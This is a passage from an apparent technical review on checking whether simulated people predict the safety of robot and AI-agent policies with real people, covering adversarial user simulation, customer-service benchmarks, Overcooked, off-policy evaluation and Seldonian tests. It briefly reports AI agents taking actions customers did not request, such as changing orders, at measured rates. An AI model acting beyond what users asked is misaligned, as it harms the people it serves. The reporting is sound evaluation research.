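Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that models of people have to be personal, contextual and dynamic. An expert and a novice judge a system differently, and a doctor may check an AI system's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. People also learn about the system as they use it, and their energy and motivation change. The paper is mainly about people who give feedback to a learning system, but the same points apply to a worker at a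 bench. It doesn't offer a replacement model, and Lindner and El-Assady concede that more realistic models will probably make learning harder.

For safety tests, the most serious problem with the basic model is that it treats each mistake as independent of the others. Suppose one worker in 20 thinks that a pause means the arm has finished, and reaches in early every time, while the other 19 never do. A model fitted to all 20 workers' choices together would make each simulated worker reach in early 5% of the time. The chance of one of them doing so ten times in a row on any given ten tries would be about one in ten trillion, so the test would almost never include the behaviour of the worker most likely to get hurt.

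*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets β vary with how reliable each piece of feedback is likely to be. This would help simulate a tired worker who makes more slips, but not one with a consistent misunderstanding, because lowering β only makes choices more random. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply the randomness to the choice of a whole policy instead of each action, so a simulated worker can keep a bad habit. In their experiments, this model predicted people's behaviour better than the standard one.

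### How to run a stress test

An evaluator can build up the difficulty in four steps:

1. *Hold out whole people.* Before fitting anything, set aside everything recorded from some of the participants. If a worker's Monday sessions help build the simulator and their Tuesday sessions test the policy, a good score may only mean that the policy suits that worker. It also helps to hold out whole simulators. Phan and colleagues tested their agents with nine user models that had played no part in training, and those trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine than those trained with GPT-5.5.
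2. *Vary the traits.* Change reach, speed, hesitation and reaction time one at a time, over the range measured in real workers, then try combinations. Keep the chance and severity of harm fixed, or report them separately, to avoid the Disobedience Gym's problem.
3. *Add a careless person and a hostile one.* The careless worker looks away, reaches for the wrong tool or leaves a hand in the way. The hostile one blocks the arm or grabs it. In HRIBench's intruder tasks, all three policies carried out their steps in the correct order in every episode, but their safety scores were only about 0.73, compared with 0.98 or more in the other tasks. After a test with fixed disturbances like these, a second version should time them to the robot's movements, as a real troublemaker would.
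4. *Search for the worst plausible behaviour.* Train the simulated person to make the robot fail, with a penalty for moving unnaturally.

He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, developed a method for the fourth step, called RIGID. The robot's policy π_R stays fixed, and the simulated person learns a new policy π′_H that maximises

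$$-R(\pi_R,\pi'_H)-\lambda\,D(\pi'_H\,\|\,\pi_H)$$

R is the reward that the robot and the person share, and D measures how far the new behaviour is from that of the original simulated person, π_H. A second network, the *discriminator*, estimates D by learning to tell the two behaviours apart. The weight λ sets the penalty for unnatural movement. When λ is zero, the simulated person does whatever causes the most trouble, and when λ is very large, they behave almost normally. RIGID tries many values of λ and plots how badly the robot does at each level of naturalness.

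In the test task, a simulated robot arm scratched an itch on a seated person's arm. The policies succeeded almost every time with the simulated person they had trained with. RIGID still found many failures in the middle of the naturalness scale, where the discriminator classified between 40% and 80% of the movements as the original person's.

The score is the area under the plotted curve, and lower is better. A standard policy scored 0.630. Retraining it on the failures RIGID found reduced this to 0.473, and the retrained policy still succeeded every time with the ordinary simulated person. Two existing methods for making policies robust scored worse. One scored 0.584 and succeeded only 83% of the time with the ordinary person, and the other scored 0.668, worse than the standard policy.

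The researchers also tested the method with real people in virtual reality. Eight novices used the robot normally, and one of the researchers tried to make it fail. At the same level of naturalness, RIGID found more damaging behaviour than the novices or the researcher did. The researcher found it easier to break the policy with the worse score, but this comparison involved only two policies and one expert.

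### Keeping the worst case plausible

If the search can use any movement, it can make almost any policy fail, but the results tell us little about real users, who don't move in arbitrary ways. If it stays too close to recorded behaviour, it misses the failures that matter. He, Erickson and colleagues report the whole curve instead of choosing a single cut-off, so a reader can see whether a failure requires bizarre behaviour or only a slightly unusual reach.

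The naturalness score has weaknesses too. In He, Erickson and colleagues' experiments, it measured similarity to another simulated person, so a movement could count as natural without looking human. To check this, they asked 15 people to compare RIGID's movements with real users' movements that had similar scores, and the participants saw little difference in naturalness. The discriminator also has no memory, so it could accept a series of ordinary postures that no person would adopt in that order.

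Simple rules can remove many of the impossible cases. Zhang and colleagues required each deviation by their tested car to be physically feasible, stay on the road, and create a conflict that the surrounding drivers could reasonably avoid. People then checked the remaining cases. Equivalent rules for a simulated worker would limit joint angles, hand speed and reaction time, and require that some reasonable robot could have prevented the harm. If no robot could have, the case is an unfair test of the policy, but the evaluator should still report it because the workplace may need a barrier.

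Filters can also be too strict. A discriminator trained on a few hundred calm handovers would probably score a stumble as unnatural, although people stumble. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) starts from records of human crashes instead of ordinary driving. For the tool-handing arm, the equivalent records are injury logs and near-miss reports. The events in them belong in the test whatever their naturalness scores, because they have happened to real people.

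A language model simulating a difficult person can easily produce a caricature. Phan and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, RealUserSim, in which hand-written instructions produced exaggerated behaviour that varied with the underlying model. A simulated customer told to be impatient may be far ruder than most impatient customers. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) instead searches automatically for personas that resemble real users and cover a wide range of their behaviour, without changing the user's goal. In 239 live interactions with people, agents trained with these personas had 23.4% higher task success and took 45.2% fewer unwanted actions than the baseline. The method needs real conversations from the same field, and the realism of those conversations limits the realism of its personas.

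Even when a worst case is plausible, the search doesn't show how often it will happen, because the search is designed to find failures. If 30% of its runs end in a collision, that is not an estimate of the risk to a real worker.

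## Checking simulated people against real ones

A stress test with simulated people can expose faults in a policy, but its results apply to real users only if the policy performs similarly with real people. Researchers can check this by running the same policies with both groups. Most direct comparisons so far involve customer-service chats or a cooking game, and they mainly measure whether the task got done.

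### The procedure

The evaluator picks several policies that should differ in safety, including one that ignores cost, and freezes them so that they stop learning. Each policy runs with simulated people and with real people who contributed nothing to the simulation. Everything else must match, including the tasks, session length, safety layer and the code that records cost.

Checking simulated people against real ones is easy to get wrong. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations between people and an AI assistant with 1,856 conversations in which a language model played the user. In three of the four planning scenarios, simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at once, while people more often went step by step. But the people had 79 different tasks, while the simulated users had 22. The people also talked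 to assistants from several companies, while the simulated users talked only to GPT models. Some of the gap in behavior may come from these differences in tasks and assistants.

The evaluator can compare three things across matched runs. The *level* is how often violations happen, which matters for deciding whether a policy meets a limit. The *ranking* is the order of the policies from safest to least safe, which matters for choosing between them. The *kinds of failure* matter for fixing a policy, since unsafe contact could occur in 5% of sessions in two tests but involve slow bumps in one and trapped fingers in the other.

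Spearman's rank correlation measures agreement between two rankings:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of policies and d_i is the difference between policy i's two ranks. A value of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, −1 means they are in reverse order, and values near 0 mean that one ranking is little help in predicting the other.

For levels, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, adapted a measure called expected calibration error, which originally compared a classifier's stated confidence with how often it was right:

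$$E=\sum_{g}w_g\,\lvert h_g-s_g\rvert$$

Each g is a group of sessions, h_g is the result with real people, s_g is the result with simulated people, and w_g is the group's share of the human sessions. Seshadri and colleagues group sessions by task difficulty and compare success rates. The same formula works for violation rates, with one group per policy.

Suppose an evaluator tests five policies for the tool-handing arm and records the share of sessions with at least one unsafe contact.

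| Policy | Simulated workers | Real workers | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 3% | 2 |
| B | 2% | 6% | 4 |
| C | 3% | 9% | 6 |
| D | 5% | 15% | 10 |
| E | 8% | 24% | 16 |

Both columns rank the policies in the same order, so every d_i is 0, the rank correlation is 1, and the simulation can be used to choose the safest policy. But the simulated rates are only a third of the real ones. With equal numbers of sessions, the calibration error is (2 + 4 + 6 + 10 + 16)/5 = 7.6 percentage points. If the limit is 10% of sessions, all five policies pass in simulation, but D and E fail with real workers, so the simulation can't be used to approve a policy.

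Multiplying the simulated rates by three would correct them in this example, but in practice the evaluator would have to show that the factor also holds for policies and people not used to calculate it.

Neither rank correlation nor calibration error is enough by itself. With three policies, a perfect rank correlation occurs by chance one time in six; with five, one time in 120. The calibration error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but overestimating harm usually reduces reward, while underestimating it can injure someone, so the evaluator should also report the direction of each gap. Two groups of real people will also differ from each other, and comparing them with the same formula shows how much error to expect even from a perfect simulation.

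### Simulated customers and real ones

The largest comparisons use τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer requests for a shop or an airline. Normally a language model plays the customer, and a program checks whether the final database matches the expected one. Two research groups replaced the simulated customer with people. This tested the kind of simulated person that evaluators of chat systems rely on, though neither group tested constrained policies.

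*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, by Xuhui Zhou, Weiwei Sun and colleagues (March 2026), is the study mentioned earlier that compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer. The people all lived in the United States, and the agent was GPT-5.2. Three separate batches of people covered all 165 tasks. The researchers scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled people, averaging six parts: communication style, how it gives information, how it asks for clarification, how it reacts to errors, how often the agent succeeds with it, and how it rates the agent.

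The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while batches of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Style was a large part of the gap. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% for people. People often gave a name and postcode and waited for the next question, whereas simulators tended to volunteer details and stay agreeable when the agent made a mistake. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable.

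A higher resemblance score did not necessarily mean better predictions. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for communication style, compared with 87.4 for people, but its calibration error was 9.6 points, close to the 8.1 points between batches of people. DeepSeek-V3.1 had an error of 11.9 points. The margins of error are too wide to show that GPT-4o predicted better than DeepSeek-V3.1, but it clearly predicted fairly well despite its unnatural style.

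A simulator that makes the agent fail more often isn't necessarily realistic either. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or sound human than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated role instructions.

#### The four-country study

Seshadri and colleagues (January 2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They used GPT-4o as the agent throughout and first varied only the simulated customer, on all 115 retail tasks. The agent's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Someone comparing agents tested with different simulators could mistake that 9-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

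The human comparison used 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, which were set by how many of five simulated runs succeeded, from none to all. Each participant did four tasks. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants and 50.0% of the time with simulated ones. These averages differ by only about 5 points because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The calibration error was 15.1. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 0%, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where that rate was 60%.

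Part of the first gap is probably a statistical artefact. The researchers selected those tasks because all five simulated runs had failed. Some of those failures would have been bad luck, so new simulated runs might also have scored above 0%. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by defining difficulty as the agent's average success across all their simulators. The second gap is harder to attribute to a statistical artefact.

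The errors were also larger for some groups than for others. The US participants were either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The participants in the other three countries were aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
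| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated average of 50.0% almost exactly matches the first group and is more than 10 points too high for the second. After adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were still about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the lower figure comes from only 22 participants. Because recruitment paired race with dialect, the study can't separate their effects. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

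This is the most worrying result in either study for a safety test, because a budget for the worst-off group protects nobody if the simulated people all behave like the best-served group.

#### Where the studies differ

In both studies, simulated customers were too polite and gave inaccurate estimates of how often the agent succeeded. Most simulators in Zhou and colleagues' study made the agent look better than it was. In Seshadri and colleagues' four-country study, simulation overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest. The studies used different agents and sets of tasks, so it isn't possible to tell which difference explains the conflicting results. Zhou and colleagues also found simulators too wordy, but Seshadri and colleagues' simulated customers used 13.4 words per turn, within the range of 11.2 to 14.8 for their human groups.

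Telling the simulator to behave more like a person did not reliably reduce its calibration error in either study. When Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to limit its politeness, the error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Eleven of the 18 tasks also moved to a different difficulty level. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini fuller instructions on 50 tasks, telling it to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it also became much more hesitant than people are, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. An evaluator who edits a simulator's prompt therefore needs to repeat the comparison with people.

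The kinds of failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people, and judged who was at fault in each. With simulated customers, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of failures and the customer alone in 40.0%. With real people, the shares were 24.5% and 62.2%. A developer working only from the simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's mistakes and too little on how it handles people who misunderstand or do only part of what it asks.

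The success measure that both studies share also often disagrees with participants' own judgments. Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had done the job. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures to be successes, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. An automatic cost signal could match people's experience just as poorly, and comparing simulated users with real ones would not reveal this if both were scored with the same faulty signal.

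#### Playing a role

The real people in both studies were playing assigned roles. A participant might, for example, have to exchange a desk lamp on behalf of a stranger. Participants had no money at stake in the refund, so they were probably less angry and less persistent than actual customers. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to screen out conversations where participants had played their roles badly, which may have removed some of the erratic behaviour that a safety test needs.

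Role-playing can also add mistakes. A real customer knows which lamp they bought, while a participant has to remember it from a paragraph of instructions. Some of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues attributed to the customer may have come from such memory mistakes. So the gap between simulated and real customers could be larger or smaller than either study found.

### Overcooked

Researchers have been checking simulated partners against real ones for longer in Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen. In the simplified version they use, two cooks put three ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and deliver it. Both get the same reward for each delivery, and a cook who stands in the wrong place blocks the other. The game is a small, safe version of the problem with the tool-handing arm, because success in both depends on the other person's habits.

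In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained some agents through self-play, in which agents play with copies of themselves, and others with a model that imitated human players. They then tested the agents with a second imitation model, the *human proxy*, built from separate recordings of human play. Self-play agents did very well with their own copies but far worse with the proxy. Agents trained with the first human model did much better with the proxy than self-play agents did.

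Then 60 people played with the agents. The agents trained with a human model scored higher overall. They were clearly ahead in three of the five kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two. Their advantage was smaller than it had been with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues guess that real players learned to work around the self-play agents' odd habits, which the proxy couldn't do. That would make the proxy too rigid, whereas the simulated customers in τ-bench were too accommodating.

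In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents often would only go round in one direction and kept colliding with the human player until the player gave way. Giving way raises the score, but a worker who learns to dodge a robot arm is making up for an unsafe policy. If the evaluator counts only completed handovers, the policy will seem to improve as the worker gets better at dodging.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained better partners for people without using recordings of people. They trained 32 self-play agents separately and saved each at three stages: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. A new agent then learned to play with all of them, so it met partners with different habits and levels of skill. It scored highest both with a simulated human player and with 114 real players, who preferred it to the alternatives.

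The researchers had used simulated partners to decide which agents were worth testing on people, and the tests with people supported their choice. Results with the simulated partners also correctly predicted the effect of a design decision. When the new agent was trained without untrained and half-trained partners, its deliveries with the simulated partners fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game, and it also did significantly worse with people. But delivery counts did not fully reflect people's preferences. Two of the other methods led to similar numbers of deliveries with real players, yet the players preferred one to the other.

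In two studies from 2026, the same method also came first with both proxies and people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent with partners that had learned to do the task while avoiding particular situations, which forced them into unusual habits. Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one for every combination of seven methods and five kitchens. The new method came first in every kitchen with both proxies and people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners during training. Its agent came first with proxies and with 73 people, who also found it less frustrating and less likely to get in their way than the five alternatives.

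This is good evidence that proxies can pick a strong partner for this game, but weaker evidence that they can rank policies in general. Agreeing with real people on the best policy is easier than agreeing on the full ranking, and in each of these studies the best policy was the method the researchers had designed. The human games lasted about a minute, which is too short to show much about what happens once a player gets used to a partner or bored with it.

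### When there is a body involved

A simulated Overcooked player only has to choose among six possible moves. When a robot touches someone, the simulation also has to model the person's body accurately, and results on this are mixed.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) trained a controller for a hip exoskeleton, a motorised frame that helps the wearer move their legs, entirely on a simulated body with bones and muscles. *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation* reports that the controller then worked on real people, reducing the energy they used by 24.3% when walking, 13.1% when running and 15.4% when climbing stairs. This was easier than simulating a customer, because walking is repetitive and depends largely on mechanics. The simulation didn't have to predict what the wearer would think of the device, or whether they would do something unexpected with it.

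Assistive VR Gym (2020) let real people interact in virtual reality with robots trained in simulation. Erickson, Gu and Kemp had trained the robots to feed a simulated person, give them a drink, scratch an itch and wash them. The original policies did poorly with real people, so the researchers used lessons from early trials to correct the simulated human bodies and retrained the policies. In a study with eight participants, the revised policies did significantly better, and the corrected bodies matched the participants more closely.

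The table tennis robots described earlier followed the same pattern, performing much better with new players when researchers had repeatedly corrected the simulated player with real data. Transfer seems to work best when the simulation has to predict mechanics, or when researchers correct it using real encounters with the robot.

These studies measured energy use, task success, comfort or rally length. A robot can improve on all of these measures while its rate of rare, dangerous contacts stays the same or rises.

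### What a comparison of violations would need

None of the studies above runs constrained policies with both simulated and real people and compares how often the policies break the constraint with each, though two come close.

Kang and colleagues counted collisions between the player and the agent, and their method had the fewest per delivery. They report collisions only for games with real people. The proxies played the same game, so counting their collisions too would have allowed a direct comparison between proxies and people. Dividing by deliveries also mixes safety with productivity. An agent with six collisions and four deliveries scores 1.5, which looks better than the score of 2 for an agent with four collisions and two deliveries, even though the first agent's player was hit more often.

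The four-country study by Seshadri and colleagues also came close to comparing violation rates. They recorded how often the agent took an action that the task didn't call for, which in a shop might mean changing an order the customer wanted left alone. The agent did this in 5.6% of simulated conversations and in 7.6% to 13.3% of conversations with people, depending on the group. If each extra action counted as a violation, the rate with people would be 1.4 to 2.4 times the simulated rate. The analogy is rough because some extra actions are harmless and participants may have asked for others by mistake.

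A proper comparison for the tool-handing arm would need at least the following:

- *The same cost on both sides.* The same code should calculate the cost from the same signals. If the simulator knows the exact position of the worker's hand and the real arm estimates it from a camera, the evaluator should add realistic camera errors to the simulation or measure the real hand separately.
- *The same safety layer.* Real workers need protection, so a safety layer will stop many movements before contact. If the simulated arm has no such layer, the real trial will look safer for reasons that have nothing to do with people. Counting attempted as well as completed unsafe actions on both sides would reveal this.
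- *Policies that differ in safety.* If all five policies have almost no violations, their ranking is mostly noise. Including a worse policy helps, but the evaluator can't let it loose on a volunteer's hand. Virtual reality or a slow, padded arm makes that possible, though people may be less careful when they know that nothing can hurt them.
- *Repeated sessions with the same people.* People's caution around the arm may change with practice, and results from the first ten minutes can't show this. The evaluator should compare violation rates session by session, since a simulated worker who never learns might match the first session and miss the tenth.
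- *Results for each group and each kind of violation.* An average can hide opposite errors, as it did with the US participants. Separate results for contact force, trapping and breaches of the minimum distance would show which parts of the simulation need work.
- *A decision rule set in advance.* For approving policies, the most useful figure is the number that pass in simulation and fail with people. In the five-policy example it is two out of five, despite the perfect rank correlation. The evaluator should decide before the trial how many such errors would rule out using the simulator for approval.

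## Estimating violation rates from limited human data

A simulator can run a million sessions with the tool-handing arm, but a study with real workers might include only 300. An evaluator can make up some of the difference by reusing records from an earlier policy, and then by planning new sessions so that each adds as much information as possible. The most useful result is an upper bound on the violation rate (here, the share of sessions with at least one unsafe event), because a low estimate from a few people may only mean that they were careful or lucky.

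### Reweighting old records

Suppose the factory has logs of 1,000 sessions with the arm's current policy, and wants to know how much cost a new policy would incur before anyone stands next to it. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates this from the logs. Its basic method, importance weighting, gives more weight to sessions in which the arm happened to act as the new policy would. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, set out the formula for reward. For cost it reads:

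$$\hat J_c(\pi_e)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_n\,C_n,\qquad w_n=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here π_b is the old policy that produced the records, π_e is the new one, N is the number of sessions, and C_n is the total cost of session n. To estimate a violation rate, the evaluator sets C_n to 1 if session n had an unsafe event and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the old policy approached the worker fast in 50% of handovers, and the new one would do so in 60%. Each fast approach in the log multiplies the session's weight by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each slow one by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A session of 20 fast handovers has a weight of 1.2²⁰, or about 38, and a session of 20 slow ones has a weight of 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01. One all-fast session therefore counts as much as more than 3,000 all-slow ones, so a single accident in it can dominate the estimate.

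The usual warning sign is a low *effective sample size*, which *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) gives as

$$n_e=\frac{\big(\sum_n w_n\big)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

If nine sessions have a weight of 1 and a tenth has a weight of 38, then n_e = 47²/1,453, so the ten sessions count as only about 1.5 sessions. The problem is much worse in long sessions because, with the two policies above, the average squared weight grows by 4% with every decision. Matching the precision of a direct test takes roughly 2.2 times as many sessions at 20 decisions, 2,500 times as many at 200, and 10¹⁷ times as many at 1,000, which is how many decisions the arm makes in one session.

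Better estimators help but don't remove the problem. One common refinement weights each step's cost only by the decisions made up to that step. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that this method's error can still grow exponentially with the number of steps. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that it isn't guaranteed to be more precise than the basic method.

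Gottesman and colleagues tried four such estimators on the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, for up to 20 steps, a policy chose among 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The learned policy always picked a single combination in a given state, so a patient whose doctors had departed from it even once got a weight of zero. Any policy's true value had to lie between −100 and 100, but the estimates from two of the methods varied by many orders of magnitude more than that. Estimates from the other two varied less, but one of these methods gave similar median values to the learned policy, the doctors, random treatment and no treatment at all, with wide uncertainty for most of them. Fitting a model of the patients and simulating the policy in it gave estimates that varied much less, but it put the learned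 policy at about 70, which is absurd because 50 already meant that nobody died.

Importance weighting can also underestimate cost, which makes a new policy look safer than it is. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) notes that when most weights are close to zero, they pull the estimate towards zero. With reward, this error is cautious because it makes the new policy look worse than it is. Suppose the old policy reached across the worker's body in 1% of sessions and the new one would do so in half. A log of 100 sessions has a 37% chance of containing no such session, and the estimated harm from reaching across would then be zero.

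Logged data can still be good enough to rank policies on simpler problems. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a robotic grasping test that scored 15 models from logged data, using a learned estimate of success instead of multiplied weights. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the models' real success rates, which ranged from 17% to 91%. This result may not carry over to tasks involving people, who can adapt to a policy in ways that objects in a bin cannot.

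### What the records leave out

Importance weighting works because most of the unknowns cancel. The probability of a whole session is the product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses:

$$P_{\pi}(\text{session})=P(s_1)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Dividing the new policy's version by the old one's cancels every term except those for the policies' own choices. The evaluator therefore doesn't need a model of the worker, as long as the worker would respond the same way under both policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists the conditions for this as positivity, exchangeability and consistency, and real people can violate all three.

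*Positivity* requires the old policy to have had some chance of taking any action that the new one might take. Without enough of this coverage, the policies that Gottesman and colleagues learned tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had nearly always treated those patients aggressively, and many had died anyway, so minimal treatment looked better in the records. Evaluating one fixed policy needs less coverage than finding the best one, because the records need to cover only what that policy would do (*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Training under a cost budget from records alone is more demanding. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find that policies trained this way can go over budget when the data contain little low-cost behaviour.

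*Exchangeability* fails when an unrecorded factor affects both the action and the outcome. Suppose a supervisor slows the arm down whenever a worker looks exhausted. The log includes the speed but not the exhaustion, and exhausted workers have more accidents, so slow sessions look dangerous and a faster policy looks safe. No statistical test on the log can rule this out. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) describes a case with a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the records, so the researchers replaced importance weighting with a fitted estimate of each treatment's long-term value. By that measure the learned policy beat current practice, with a p-value of 0.048 under one definition of reward and 0.0002 under another. The paper attributes the apparent gain to unrecorded differences between patients. Adding more patients would have narrowed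 the interval without removing this bias.

An evaluator can instead ask how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to overturn the result. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) calculates upper and lower bounds on a policy's value for a given strength, where 1 means no unrecorded cause. In a sepsis simulation, the bounds separated a better policy from a worse one up to a strength of 5.6, compared with 1.75 for a simpler method. The method assumes that the unrecorded cause affects only one decision, which is plausible for a single choice at admission but not for a supervisor who watches the worker all day.

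Adaptive people are most likely to break the *consistency* condition, which requires that the recorded outcome is the one that would have followed if the new policy had taken the same actions. A worker responds to what they have come to expect of the arm as well as to its latest movement. For example, they may take a pause as the end of the handover if the arm rarely stops, but make little of it if the arm always pauses. If the state doesn't include those expectations, the response probabilities don't cancel when old sessions are reweighted, and reweighting can't supply reactions that nobody had. Old records are therefore more useful for bystanders than for partners, and estimating violation rates for partners requires some sessions with the new policy.

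### Releasing a policy only if it passes a test

An uncertain estimate can still support a cautious decision. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed algorithms that return a new policy only when the data give high confidence that it meets a limit on harm. They call them *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The requirement is

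$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

where D is the data, a(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns, g measures harm so that anything above zero is unacceptable, and δ is the accepted chance of getting it wrong. The procedure has five steps:

1. The user defines g and picks δ, for example 5%.
2. The algorithm splits the data into two parts.
3. It uses the first part to choose one candidate policy that should perform well and is likely to pass the test.
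4. It uses the second part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's harm.
5. If the bound is at or below zero, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the current policy stays in place.

The split matters because the candidate was chosen for performing best on the first part of the data, and some of that performance is luck. Testing one candidate after another on the same second part until one passes would again select partly for luck.

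Thomas and colleagues tested a Seldonian algorithm for reinforcement learning on insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes, using a detailed simulator of human metabolism. The policy calculated the dose before each meal, and g was positive if a new policy caused more low blood sugar than the current one. A standard algorithm with a penalty for low blood sugar often proposed policies that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. However, the simulated patients took the doses they were told to take, and the researchers did not intend the algorithm for direct clinical use. The limit was also relative, so a policy that caused frequent low blood sugar could pass if the current policy caused at least as much.

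How much data the test needs depends on how it calculates the bound. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed rate for n independent sessions. Suppose the limit is 5% of sessions and the arm has violations in 2%. With 500 sessions of the candidate itself, the bound is 2% + 5.5% = 7.5%, so the arm fails. With 2,000 sessions, the bound is 4.7% and the arm passes. If the 2,000 sessions come from an older policy and the weights can reach 38, the margin is 38 times as large and the bound exceeds 100%. Reducing the margin to 2.7% again would take almost 3 million sessions.

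An earlier draft, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), explains that the reinforcement-learning version avoids such huge margins by using Student's t-test. The method is called "quasi-Seldonian" because the t-test's guarantee is only approximate. The approximation is reasonable for blood sugar, which varies every day, but dangerous for rare accidents. If 100 sessions contain no violations, the data have no spread, and the t-test gives an upper bound of zero. Even a policy with a true violation rate of 3% would produce 100 sessions without a violation about one time in 20.

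*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies the idea to constrained learning by testing every update. It estimates the new policy's safety from sessions run under the previous policy, again with importance weights and a t-test. Others have applied the same split and test to language models. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own solution but can't regulate a policy someone else trained. It also distinguishes the high-probability bounds of Seldonian methods from bounds on expected harm. Bounds on expected harm are less conservative but allow occasional violations.

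### No violations in 300 sessions

When old records can't settle the matter, the evaluator has to plan new sessions with the frozen policy. The best possible outcome is no violations at all, and the *rule of three* converts it into a bound. If the true rate is p and sessions are independent, the chance of n clean sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

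After 300 clean sessions, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1%. One violation would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and two to about 2.1%. By the same rule, the insulin algorithm's 200 clean trials bound its failure rate on those simulated patients at about 1.5%. It would take 30,000 handovers without an injury to support a claim of fewer than one injury in 10,000.

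Sessions with the same person are not independent. If a worker has a habit of reaching in early, it will probably appear in all of their sessions, and a careful worker's tenth clean session adds little to the first nine. The standard correction divides the number of sessions by a *design effect*:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k\,m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here k is the number of people, m is the number of sessions each, and ρ is the within-person correlation. The correlation is 0 if a person's sessions are unrelated and 1 if they are all alike. With 30 people, 10 sessions each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 300 sessions then count as about 81 independent ones, and the bound rises to 3/81, or about 3.7%.

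| People | Sessions each | Total sessions | Effective sessions at ρ = 0.3 | Upper bound if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 188 | 1.6% |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 81 | 3.7% |
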